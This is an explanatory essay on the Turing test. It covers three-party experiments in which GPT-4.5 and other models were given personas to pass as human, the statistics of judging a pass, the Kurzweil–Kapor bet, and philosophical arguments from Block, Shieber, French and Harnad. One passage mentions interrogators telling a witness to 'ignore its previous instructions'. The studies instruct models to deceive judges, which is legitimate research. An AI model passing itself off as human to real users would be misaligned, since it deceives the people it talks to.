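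HAL had an even easier role, because real 15-month-olds give irrelevant answers so often that a judge learns almost nothing from one more. A simple program is therefore hardest to catch at a toddler's level, even though that seems the natural place to start before working up to an adult's. Imitating a child for five minutes is also very different from having a child's command of language, which includes everything the child could have said in answer to other questions.

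The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that began in 1991, rewarded similar evasions. Education Week's *You Be The Judge* (1993) reported that the third contest offered $100,000 to the designer of a program that could convince a panel of judges it was human. Nobody ever won the grand prize, but each year a smaller prize went to the program that seemed most human, however unconvincing. Entrants therefore had more to gain from changing the subject cleverly than from slow work on understanding. Hutchens won the smaller prize in 1996, and Eugene Goostman came second in 2005 and 2008. Treister-Goren and Hutchens thought the contest had done nothing to advance artificial intelligence, but blamed the programs it attracted rather than Turing's test.

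### Jones and Bergen's three-party test

Most tests of chat models have paired a judge with one witness. *Who are you?* describes the largest, an online game in which over 1.5 million players chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. Players identified their partner correctly 68 per cent of the time overall, and 60 per cent when the partner was a model. This design is flawed because a judge who calls nearly everyone human will let nearly every machine pass.

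A three-party test avoids this by making the interrogator choose between a person and a machine. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran one with 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator questioned a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes. A typical conversation had only about eight messages, each limited to 300 characters.

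The machines were three language models and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple written rules. All the language models were instructed to convince the interrogator that they were human, and were given recent news and facts about the game. In some rounds, two of them were also given the persona of a rather introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after testing five prompts and seven models.

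The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the human, with the number of games in brackets.

| Machine | Students | Prolific participants |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% (107) | 76% (147) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% (108) | 65% (139) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% (53) | 47% (70) |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% (65) | 42% (76) |
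| ELIZA | 18% (60) | 27% (73) |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% (54) | 25% (71) |

When GPT-4.5 used the persona, interrogators chose it over a real person as the human in 73 per cent of games overall. In earlier three-party tests with older models, interrogators identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time.

ELIZA served as a check that interrogators were not just guessing. They usually recognised it, but it still won 23 per cent of its games, about the same share as GPT-4o. Some interrogators chose ELIZA as the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. So even a very simple program can win a fair number of games by not behaving like the chatbots people know.

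This helps to explain how a machine can win more than half its games. If judges could see no difference between GPT-4.5 and a human, it would win about 50 per cent of the time. It won 73 per cent, so they noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion, because the persona fitted their idea of a human better than the real human did. The human players weren't told to act like a casual, slangy 19-year-old, and they might have won more often if they had been.

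The interrogators rarely asked the kind of question Turing had in mind. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few tried this. Better interrogators may have been more likely to try these tactics, so the tactics may not fully explain their success. People who said they knew a lot about language models did no better than others.

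Eugene Goostman's persona and GPT-4.5's both make short, careless answers look natural. GPT-4.5's result is still much stronger, because it had to beat a real person in every game, and an excuse for bad answers only makes a machine harder to rule out.

### How many judgements a pass needs

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50 per cent. This rule makes a small experiment easier to pass than a large one. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 won 42 per cent of its 76 games against Prolific participants. This is not significantly below 50 per cent, so strictly it passed, but a machine whose true win rate is 42 per cent would often pass an experiment of this size.

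A test needs enough judgements to tell a machine that wins 50 per cent of the time from one that wins 60 per cent. If the true rate is 50 per cent, the win rate measured over *n* judgements will usually be slightly higher or lower. The typical size of this error, called the standard error, is 0.5/√*n*. In 95 per cent of experiments, the measured rate will be within 1.96 standard errors of 50 per cent.

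With 100 judgements, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a machine with a true rate of 50 per cent will usually score between 40 and 60 per cent. The experiment will fail to distinguish it from a machine with a true rate of 60 per cent about half the time, because the second machine will score above that range in only about half of experiments.

Researchers usually want at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. The number of judgements this takes is roughly:

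n = [(1.96 × 0.50 + 0.84 × 0.49) / 0.10]² ≈ 194

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the 80 per cent chance of detection. The 0.50 and 0.49 are the square roots of *p*(1 − *p*) for win rates *p* of 50 and 60 per cent, and the 0.10 is their difference.

| Judgements | Usual range for a 50% machine | Chance of detecting a 60% machine |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 34–66% | About 1 in 5 |
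| 100 | 40–60% | About 1 in 2 |
| 194 | 43–57% | About 4 in 5 |
| 400 | 45–55% | About 49 in 50 |

The same numbers apply to telling 50 per cent from 40. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of judgements needed, so telling 50 per cent from 55 takes almost 800. These figures assume that the judgements are independent. Ten verdicts from one gullible person provide much less information than one verdict each from ten people. Jones and Bergen's five-minute design handles this well because no interrogator met the same machine more than once.

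By this standard, GPT-4.5's result with the persona is very secure, because it won 185 of 254 games, more than seven standard errors above 50 per cent. LLaMa's pass among the students is much weaker. It won 49 of 108 games, which is compatible with a true win rate from about 36 to 55 per cent.

Including ELIZA shows that the interrogators could recognise a bad imitation, but it does not solve this problem. An experiment large enough to show that a machine winning 20 per cent of its games does worse than chance can still be too small to show the same for one winning 40 per cent. It is better to test whether a machine wins significantly *more* than half its games, as Jones and Bergen also did, because a small experiment then makes passing harder. The alternative is to set a threshold in advance, say 45 per cent, and pass the machine only if the whole range of plausible win rates lies above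 it.

### Longer games and newer models

Because five minutes is a short time to get to know someone, Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 new Prolific participants, who had to converse for the full 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then.

| Machine | Games won | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with persona | 89 of 150 | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 84 of 151 | 56% |
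| ELIZA | 16 of 95 | 17% |

The interrogators could not find the human even with the extra time. GPT-5's win rate of 59 per cent is borderline significantly above chance, so the experiment is better evidence that people can't spot GPT-5 than that they prefer it to real people. It is also hard to say whether the extra time affected GPT's win rate, because the model changed along with the time limit.

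The best-known weakness of the five-minute result was that it depended on a persona researchers had written. Without that persona, GPT-4.5 won only 36 per cent of its games. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggested that the models could appear human but might be less able to work out for themselves how to do so.

A test in Finland casts some doubt on this, at least for newer models. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) described their experiment to the model and asked it for a prompt that would make a language model a believable imitator. They then gave that prompt to ChatGPT 5.2. The prompt called for a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who typed quickly on a phone, left sentences unfinished, forgot details and avoided lists. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answers.

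Of the 36 judges, 17 picked the human, 16 picked the machine and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the model would fail, because Finnish makes up a small part of the text that models learn from and everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language.

The judges' explanations show that colloquial Finnish misled them. They cited it as a sign of a human writer in 23 interim assessments, of which only two were correct and 15 were wrong, because the colloquial answer usually came from the machine. The judges were looking for the mistakes that a human impostor would make. In earlier studies in which people pretended to belong to a group, language had been the best clue, since outsiders tend to get the local way of speaking slightly wrong. The Finnish judges did somewhat better when they looked for a personal history or asked about the known limits of language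 models.

With only 36 final verdicts, though, this is a very weak pass. Judges who could pick the human nearly two times in three might well have produced the same result. The judges asked only about five questions on average, even though the games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, much longer than Jones and Bergen's. They must have spent most of the time writing, waiting and answering other people's questions. The number of exchanges is probably a better measure of a test's difficulty than its length in minutes.

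In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people tried to tell real group discussions from ones written by a language model. They identified the human discussion 61 per cent of the time, and the length of the discussion made no significant difference to their accuracy.

Turing chose typing so that voices would not give the players away, and voices still gave machines away in *Human or Machine?* (2026), which tested systems that reply out loud. Listeners took the best of them for human 38 per cent of the time in English and 37 per cent in Chinese, compared with 87 and 70 per cent for real speakers. GPT-4o was taken for human 26 per cent of the time in English. These are not the newest systems, and the gap may have narrowed.

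### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

The best-known attempt to set a stricter test is a 2002 bet between Mitchell Kapor, a software entrepreneur, and Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who writes about the future of technology. Kapor bet that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *Bet 1*). The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

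*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) leaves the detailed procedures to a committee but sets the main rules. As Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* quotes them, a test session consists of at least three trials, and the committee appoints three human judges and three human "foils", who compete with the computer. The judges interview the computer and each foil by text for two hours apiece, so one judge spends eight hours on a trial. The computer then has to meet two conditions:

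1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
2. When the judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, its median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the foils.

Two hours is eight times as long as Jones and Bergen's longest games, and a judge can spend all of it following up suspicious answers. A persona that works for eight messages may not work for that long. A 19-year-old who never says much may become less believable in the second hour, and the machine has to remember everything it has made up about its life. The ranking also makes it harder for a machine to pass just because some judges call everyone human.

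But although the bet requires long interviews, its three verdicts are far too few to measure a win rate. A machine with an even chance of fooling each judge would meet the first condition in half of all trials, and one with a one-in-four chance would still meet it in about one trial in six. An experiment that combined the bet's two-hour interviews with a couple of hundred judges would be far more convincing than either the bet or the published studies, but it would take about 800 hours of judges' time if each judge questioned one person and one machine.

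Eugene Goostman did not settle the bet. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, published a transcript to show why, and expected a long period of dubious claims that machines had passed. The games in Jones and Bergen's experiments were also much too short to meet the bet's rules. The bet runs until 2029, and forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) have given a machine an 85 per cent chance of passing under its rules before 2030.

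## Does success in conversation show general intelligence?

Suppose a machine held its own against real people for the full two hours that Kapor and Kurzweil's bet demands, and did so with hundreds of judges. Many people would take this as proof of general intelligence. Their reasoning needs three premises:

1. An open conversation can call on any mental ability.
2. If the machine lacks one of these abilities, a good judge will find the gap.
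3. Nothing without these abilities could keep the conversation up by other means.

Even a perfect judge sees only words, so success in conversation shows intelligence only if we can rule out that a machine produced the right words without it.

This isn't quite Turing's own argument, because he wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think, not to answer it. But Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, points out that nobody would accept a test of calculating square roots as a replacement. Anyone who prefers conversation therefore needs a reason to connect it with thinking. That connection is older than computers, and some scholars find a forerunner of the test in Descartes' *Discourse on the Method*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*.

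Conversation has advantages as a test. It covers a broad range of topics, since a judge can move from a joke to a chess problem to a dispute with a landlord. There is no fixed answer key that developers could train a model on, and the judge can follow up on a vague answer, unlike in a multiple-choice test. The judge also doesn't need a theory of how the mind works. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, Harnad (1991) argues that people can't observe one another's minds and have to rely on behaviour, so it would be arbitrary to refuse a machine the same benefit of the doubt.

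According to Shieber, people who accept the Turing test think intelligence is like fluency in Italian, while people who reject it think intelligence is like having a cold. If Pietro has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour, it would be silly to say he is only faking fluency, because being fluent means being able to speak like that. But Peter, who coughs and stays in bed, may well be faking a cold, because having a cold means having a germ.

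### A machine that looks up its replies

The best-known case for the cold comes from the philosopher Ned Block. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines a machine that works like this:

1. Programmers list every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side's replies all make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
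2. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence.
3. The judge answers. The machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth, and so on.

This machine would give sensible replies to anything a judge typed, yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other, which makes him seem brilliant to anyone who doesn't know how he does it.

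Block argues that a machine can deserve credit for its intelligence even though people programmed it. If it had general methods for learning and solving problems, it would deserve credit for what it worked out, just as children deserve credit for what they do with the brains their parents gave them. He also does not require a machine to think as people do. He thinks it would be chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent just because they processed information very differently from us. He claims only that some ways of producing sensible replies, such as looking them up, take no intelligence.

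Block estimates that the list would contain about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He thinks this doesn't weaken his argument, because he is attacking a view about what intelligence means, and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

Shieber accepts that such a machine is logically possible and asks how long a test a physically possible one could pass. The calculation is surprisingly short. English carries about one bit of information per character, because readers can often guess the next letter, so the number of things a judge might plausibly type doubles with each character. After *n* characters, the machine needs about 2ⁿ stored replies. A very generous estimate of what the whole universe could store is 10²⁰⁰ bits, so the machine runs out of room when:

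n = log₂(10²⁰⁰) ≈ 670 characters

That is about 140 words, or less than a minute of talk. Even if the estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit would be only about 800 words, or four minutes.

In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber also allows for the time a signal takes to retrieve a reply from a distant part of the store. This lowers the limit on the length of the conversation to about 27 seconds. A more realistic machine, storing a terabit per cubic centimetre within a mile of the judge, could keep up a conversation for less than six seconds, or about 19 words.

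The storage limit matters only if the machine can handle questions the judge did not ask, since storing the answers to one particular conversation is easy. Shieber therefore treats the judge's questions as a sample. Someone who throws darts at random at a black board with a red patch, and hits red 75 times out of 100, can be fairly sure that more than half of the board is red. Similarly, suppose a machine replies sensibly in at least three-quarters of *k* randomly chosen conversations. If it could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance of its doing so well would be less than e^(−k/16). This bound is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

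I find this a convincing answer to the pure lookup machine, but the dartboard argument works only if the darts are thrown at random, and judges do not choose their questions at random from everything anyone could say. In Jones and Bergen's games, most judges made small talk. A machine could do well on the kinds of questions people usually ask and badly on most others.

Block also suggests a smaller machine, which would exploit the fact that real people misread questions, get bored and ramble. If it only had to do as well as most people, it could combine a modest number of stored conversations with some conversational tricks. Shieber's calculation does not rule out this machine, because the machine would not store a reply to everything. It would fail as soon as a judge went beyond the stored conversations and saw through the tricks, so whether it passed would depend on the judge.

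Language models are not lookup machines either, because they reply to sentences nobody has typed before, and no store of past conversations could cover them all. But a model can answer a new question by adapting answers to similar ones in its training text. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls this approximate retrieval, according to *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 conference lecture. Approximate retrieval requires more intelligence than a lookup machine has, but it may require less than the ability the question was meant to test.

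### Judges who miss too much, or notice too much

People readily credit a talking machine with understanding it lacks, a tendency called the ELIZA effect after Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot. ELIZA looked for key words and ranked them. "Father" ranked above "everybody", so if someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it could reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" It changed "you" to "I" and "me" to "you" to repeat users' sentences back to them. If it found no key word, it could return to an earlier sentence containing "my" or give a stock reply. Block recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary wanted to talk to the program in private and asked him to leave the room.

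Defenders of the test can reply that ELIZA fools only poor judges, and Block agrees that people who set out to explore its limits are rarely fooled for long. But if a "good" judge is just one who can find the gap, it is true by definition that good judges will find it. Defenders therefore need another way to identify good judges in advance. Expertise does not seem to work, since Jones and Bergen's interrogators did no better if they said they knew a lot about language models.

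The judges' questions matter at least as much. An earlier version of Jones and Bergen's study, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), sorts them into categories that include the weather, the time, what is outside the window and what the other player does for fun. A machine can answer the question about the window by making up a view. The study also sorts the judges' reasons for their verdicts, and those categories include slang, lower-case letters and relaxed typing, which are matters of style. A judge who decides by style has not tested whether the machine can reason, so that judge's wrong verdict is not evidence that it can.

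Judges can also unknowingly supply the intelligence themselves. The lecture essay describes Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1904 an official investigation declared the horse's abilities genuine. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when the horse could not see the questioner's face. Hans stopped tapping when he saw tiny changes in the questioner's expression. HAL's trainer gave her program more visible help when she turned its stray remarks into requests.

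A transcript of a successful conversation is weaker evidence for its readers than the conversation was for the judge, because only the judge knows that the questions were free and unrehearsed. Shieber notes that a judge who keeps to topics a program handles well can produce an impressive transcript that proves nothing.

The psychologist Robert French worried that a good judge would be too hard to fool in a Turing test. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) proposes "subcognitive" questions, whose answers depend on associations that people build up without noticing. The day before the test, the judge asks a group of people these questions and averages their answers. During the test, the judge asks both players the same questions and decides that the one whose answers are closer to the average is the human.

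One set of questions asks how plausible invented words are as names, from 0 to 10, such as "Flugblogs" for a breakfast cereal or "Flugly" for a child's teddy bear. "Flugblogs" is an awful name, perhaps because it calls up "ugh" and "blob", while "Flugly" is rather sweet because it also suggests "snuggly" and "cuddly". Other questions use ordinary words and ask, for example, how good dry leaves are as hiding places, or purses as weapons. Another test relies on reaction times, since people recognise "butter" as a word faster just after seeing "bread". French (2000) argues in *Peeking behind the screen* that typed questions can reveal even physical differences between the players.

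French thinks a machine could answer like a person only if it had lived like one, falling off bicycles and tasting strawberries. But he doesn't conclude that a machine would be unintelligent if it failed. He imagines an island where seagulls are the only things that fly. Its philosophers decide that a machine can fly if they can't tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters, jets and bats would all fail. The islanders' test is for flying like a seagull, and in French's view Turing's game similarly tests for thinking like a human from a particular culture.

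French's prediction about machines looks less secure now. He assumed that someone would have to program the associations into a machine one by one or let it live a human life. He did not consider that it might learn them from text, though people do write about things like children hiding in leaves. In 2001 the researcher Peter Turney claimed that a program could find human-like answers by counting how often words occurred together in 350 million web pages. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* replied that the program failed on even simple questions because it took no account of context or of how concepts relate to one another. Language models do use context, so that failure is a poor guide to how they would perform. If one of them matched people's ratings, it would show that text carries more of human experience than French thought, but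 not that the model had had those experiences itself.

### What typing leaves out

Conversation can plausibly call on any mental ability that people can put into words. Harnad objects that people do much more than write to each other, such as recognising things, picking them up and finding their way around them. He therefore proposes a Total Turing Test, in which a robot must do everything people can do in the real world, indistinguishably from a person.

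Harnad suspected that no machine could pass even the typed test without some capacity to deal with objects, whether or not the test exercised that capacity. Learning what words mean from other words alone, he argued, is like learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary, where each definition leads only to more definitions. Some words have to be connected to things first. This is the symbol grounding problem. He found it hard to imagine a machine using only "hearsay" to talk coherently about objects indefinitely.

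Language models have done much better by learning from text alone than Harnad expected. LLaMa-3.1, which handles only text, won more than half of its 15-minute games against people. Those games were short, but the result is still good evidence against his guess that typed conversation needs a foundation in seeing and handling things. It also strengthens his other point, because if a machine can converse well without being able to see or act, conversation cannot show that a machine can do either.

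Harnad also wanted a robot because of the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room" argument. Searle imagines that he knows no Chinese but answers messages in Chinese by following rules for which symbols to send back. He concludes that if a computer passes the typed test by following the same rules, passing does not show that it understands. Harnad holds that this argument works against the typed test but not against the Total Turing Test. Shieber dismisses it as assuming on faith that nothing that merely manipulates symbols could be intelligent. Searle's argument is about understanding, though, and a machine that understands nothing in his sense might still handle the whole range of tasks that people handle.

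Many of the abilities that infants show rarely appear in conversation. A chat model may correctly answer that a hidden cup is still there but be unable to keep track of one in a video. Judges could send pictures and videos, but that would be a different test from Turing's.

How much this counts against the argument depends on what general intelligence covers. If it covers only intellectual tasks, a system doesn't need to be able to catch a ball, and a typed conversation leaves out fairly little. But a typed conversation leaves out a lot if general intelligence also includes what a one-year-old can do with a cloth and a toy.

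### Fluent language and other abilities

Fluent talk is better evidence of some abilities than of others, even among abilities that people can put into words. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of competence. Formal linguistic competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language. It includes knowing that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not, that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are", and that "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine although "a days" is not. Functional linguistic competence is using language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and working out what other people think.

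People treat good language as a sign of good thinking because the two usually occur together in everyday life. Nearly everyone who can explain in good English why a car won't start, for example, also knows something about cars. Mahowald and colleagues call this inference a fallacy when it is applied to machines. They also warn against the reverse mistake of concluding that a model is bad at language because it reasons badly.

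The evidence that language and thought can be separate comes from human brains. The areas that respond when people read or hear sentences do not respond when the same people do sums, follow a logical argument, read computer code or think about someone else's state of mind. People with global aphasia, usually caused by a stroke, have lost nearly all their ability to speak and understand speech, but some can still play chess, do arithmetic, reason about cause and effect, and cope with complicated social situations.

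*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that this distinction needs more justification, and that separate mechanisms in an adult brain would not show that language and thought develop separately in a child. The objection is fair and limits what the aphasia cases prove, but it does not undermine the more modest point that one can be present without the other.

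The evidence is mixed on whether formal and functional language abilities are separate inside a language model. *Left-Right Asymmetry in Predicting Brain Activity From LLMs' Representations* followed one model through its training. The model began to write well-formed prose after between 5 and 13 billion tokens, but its scores on school mathematics and common sense showed no similar jump at that point. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for the circuit behind each of ten tasks in five models. A circuit is the small part of a network that is enough to do a task when researchers disable everything else. Circuits for grammar overlapped little with circuits for reasoning, but circuits for different grammar tasks also overlapped little with one another. However, a circuit for one formal task did other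 formal tasks better than it did functional ones. So models have no single "language area" of the kind that Mahowald and colleagues describe in people, though their formal and functional abilities seem partly separate.

Fluent conversation is weaker evidence of general intelligence when a model has been trained on vast amounts of human text, because that training directly produces fluent, human-sounding prose. A child who speaks well has had to learn about the world along the way, but a model might become fluent without that knowledge.

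Learning to predict words can also teach a model some reasoning and knowledge, because, as Mahowald and colleagues point out, people put a great deal of both into words. They judged functional competence "patchy" in the models of the time, and developers have since improved it a great deal with further training aimed at reasoning. *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* uses the same distinction to reject the choice between "empty parrots" and machines that fully understand. The distinction lets us assess each ability separately instead of giving a single verdict of "human" or "machine".

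A model can reach the right answer without using the intended rule. The lecture essay describes a study that gave OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models puzzles in which coloured grids change according to a hidden rule. When the models produced the correct grid, they stated the intended rule only about 70 per cent of the time. People who got the grid right stated it about 90 per cent of the time, a difference that marking only the grids would not have shown.

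### Is success sufficient?

Block's machine shows that success in conversation does not logically guarantee intelligence, but Shieber's calculation shows that the machine could never exist. Shieber says this answers Block without proving that passing the test is sufficient to show intelligence. A machine might still pass by some physically possible method without having general intelligence, and the judges in published tests have not searched hard enough to rule this out.

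The boldest recent defence comes from four researchers in philosophy, computer science and linguistics. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answer that it does. They argue that by reasonable standards "we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent", in a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* According to an account by Erika Johnson of UC San Diego, they reject the idea of one decisive test and look instead for increasingly demanding evidence, as people do when they judge one another:

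| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Turing test | Basic literacy and adequate conversation |
| Expert | Gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning |
| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific breakthroughs |

They held in February 2026 that leading models already met the first two levels. They do not require the third, because few humans reach it, and they do not think a machine must share every feature of human thought.

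This argument is much better than one from conversation alone. Conversation is only its lowest level, and it rests mostly on solving hard problems in many fields, where fluent prose is not enough to get the answer right. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the four slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", but considers the question itself the bigger problem. This objection has some merit, since people who agree with all their evidence can still say yes if they think of intelligence as solving intellectual problems, or no if they think it includes finding a hidden toy.

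Other defenders of the test deny that machines have passed it. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) regard passing as evidence of human-like intelligence, and as a marker of artificial general intelligence that matters in business and law. They object that none of the studies reporting a pass followed Turing's instructions precisely. They ran the three-player game with GPT-4, following those instructions as closely as they could, and only one participant mistook the model for the human. GPT-4 is an old model by late 2026, so this result is a poor guide to how a current model would do, but it shows that the same kind of game can give very different results with a different model and stricter rules.

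### Is it necessary? The infant as a test case

A ten-month-old would fail any conversation test. But babies of about that age expect people to take the easy route to a goal and will search for a toy under a cloth, and they are about to learn a language from scratch. None of these abilities requires success in conversation.

It is less clear whether language is necessary for *general* intelligence. Someone who thinks it is can reply that babies do not have general intelligence yet, since they cannot handle the range of tasks an adult can. People with global aphasia are a better counterexample, because some keep a wide range of adult abilities with hardly any language. But most of them had language for decades before they lost it. These cases show that much cognition can develop before language or survive its loss, but not that anyone could reach an adult's general intelligence without ever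 having had a language.

The claim that conversation is necessary for intelligence is even weaker for machines, because a typed test requires specifically human conversation. Block points out that an intelligent machine might have a "machinish" style that gives it away, or might have some reason not to show its intelligence. Turing accepted that failing the test proves little. French adds that intelligence comes in degrees, from spiders through sparrows, dogs and monkeys to eight-year-olds and adults, whereas the test gives only a pass or a fail. The test would therefore put a ten-month-old, a dog and a spider in the same class.

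### How much weight does it carry as evidence?

According to Shieber, the philosopher James Moor takes the more modest view that a good conversation is evidence of intelligence, though later evidence can overturn that conclusion. This seems right, and it allows some conversations to be much better evidence than others.

Suppose a judge tests whether a machine can reason about space by asking how to get a particular sofa round a particular bend in the stairs. Assume, for illustration, that machines with the ability answer such questions correctly 80 per cent of the time, and fluent machines without it 20 per cent of the time. A right answer then multiplies the odds that the machine has the ability by four. A friendly reply to "How was your weekend?" barely changes the odds, because either kind of machine would give one almost every time. Ten right answers to questions like the sofa one would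 multiply the odds by about a million if they were independent, but by far less if one shortcut, such as always suggesting to stand the sofa on end, worked for all ten.

Before language models, almost any long, fluent conversation with a program would have been strong evidence of general intelligence, because a program seemed unlikely to manage one without a good deal of general ability. Fluency alone is now weak evidence, but correct answers to unfamiliar problems are still strong evidence, whether or not the machine gives them in a chatty style or passes for human.

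### Is it a good goal?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought Turing's test was just the goal that people building thinking machines needed. French strongly disagreed. In his seagull analogy, engineers trying to fool the island's philosophers would spend years on feathers and on dipping in flight, and might never build a jet. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, made a similar complaint about the Loebner Prize, which he said had no clear purpose and was inappropriate to the technology of the time.

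In *Rethinking the Evaluating Framework for Natural Language Understanding in AI Systems*, Vera, Moya and Barraza (2023) propose testing machines on language learning instead of imitation. A human teacher would instruct a machine in words until it could describe its surroundings at roughly the level of a three-year-old, then repeat this in another language. The test would last at least two and a half hours, and two independent laboratories would have to confirm any success. It would reward learning over pretending, much as Turing's child machine would have. But they want the machine to start without any preloaded data or algorithms. They can't mean this literally, because a machine with no algorithm could not learn.

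Turing's test has proved a better goal for conversational machines than its critics expected, because people want machines they can talk to. But passing for human takes different skills from being a useful assistant, and a developer who aimed only to pass the test would have to teach a machine to hide much of what it can do. Turing's imaginary player took about 30 seconds over a sum and got it wrong, and GPT-4.5 did best when it posed as a slangy young person with little to say.

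## Age equivalents and the order of milestones

GPT-4.5 passed for a 19-year-old in short chats, and nobody concluded that it had a 19-year-old's mind. People are less careful with younger ages. An expert placed HAL at 15 months, and Kosinski compared GPT-4's grasp of false beliefs to a six-year-old's. Saying that a machine has a six-year-old's mind goes much further than saying that it scored like a six-year-old on one test, because it implies that the machine can also do most other things six-year-olds do.

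### How a score becomes an age

In 1905 Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a test for French schoolchildren with norms for each age, according to Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*. Test publishers still work in much the same way. They give the test to a large sample of children and find the typical score at each age. Suppose these are the results for a test with 30 questions:

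| Age | Typical score |
|---|---|
| 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 18 |
| 6 | 22 |
| 7 | 24 |

A child who scores 20 is halfway between the typical scores for ages five and six, so the child's age equivalent is five and a half. Gaining a year takes six more right answers at the bottom of this table but only two at the top, where a couple of lucky guesses can make a child seem a year older.

In 1916 Lewis Terman divided this "mental age" by the child's real age to get an intelligence quotient, or IQ, which psychologists usually multiply by 100. A five-year-old with a mental age of six would have an IQ of 120. Modern tests instead compare children with others of the same age. They set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread, at 15.

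An age equivalent only restates a score. Treating it as a description of a mind assumes that abilities grow together. In children they roughly do, because all of a child's abilities have had the same number of years to develop. If a girl names pictures as well as a typical six-year-old, she can very probably also use a spoon and find a toy under a cloth. Even so, Adams and colleagues point out that one person's skill often varies considerably between areas. A machine's abilities need not develop together at all, because a developer can add a million pages of law to the training data without adding any video.

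### The program with a four-year-old's IQ

ConceptNet, a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), holds everyday facts that web users contributed, such as "a steering wheel is part of a car". In *Measuring an Artificial Intelligence System's Performance on a Verbal IQ Test*, Ohlsson, Sloan and colleagues (2015) gave ConceptNet the verbal part of a standard IQ test for children aged four to seven. They wrote fewer than 500 lines of code to turn each question into a set of concepts and return the fact that best fitted them.

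The real questions are secret, so the researchers made up the examples below in the same style. On each part of the test, the average four-year-old scores 10 and the standard deviation is 3.

| Part | Example | Score, if ConceptNet is four |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | What is a house? | 13 |
| Similarities | Pen and pencil are both ... | 13 |
| Information | Where can you find a penguin? | 10 |
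| Word reasoning | You can see through it. It is square and you can open it. | 7 |
| Comprehension | Why do people shake hands? | 7 |

A score of 13 beats about 84 per cent of four-year-olds, and a score of 7 beats about 16 per cent.

ConceptNet's verbal IQ depended on the age the researchers assigned it, because an examiner looks up a child's score in the table for the child's age, and ConceptNet had no age. On the standard combination of three parts of the test, its IQ was 100 as a four-year-old, 88 as a five-year-old and 72 as a seven-year-old. The test's rules also let an examiner choose which three parts to count. Compared with four-year-olds, ConceptNet was at the 79th percentile with its best three parts and at the 21st with its worst three.

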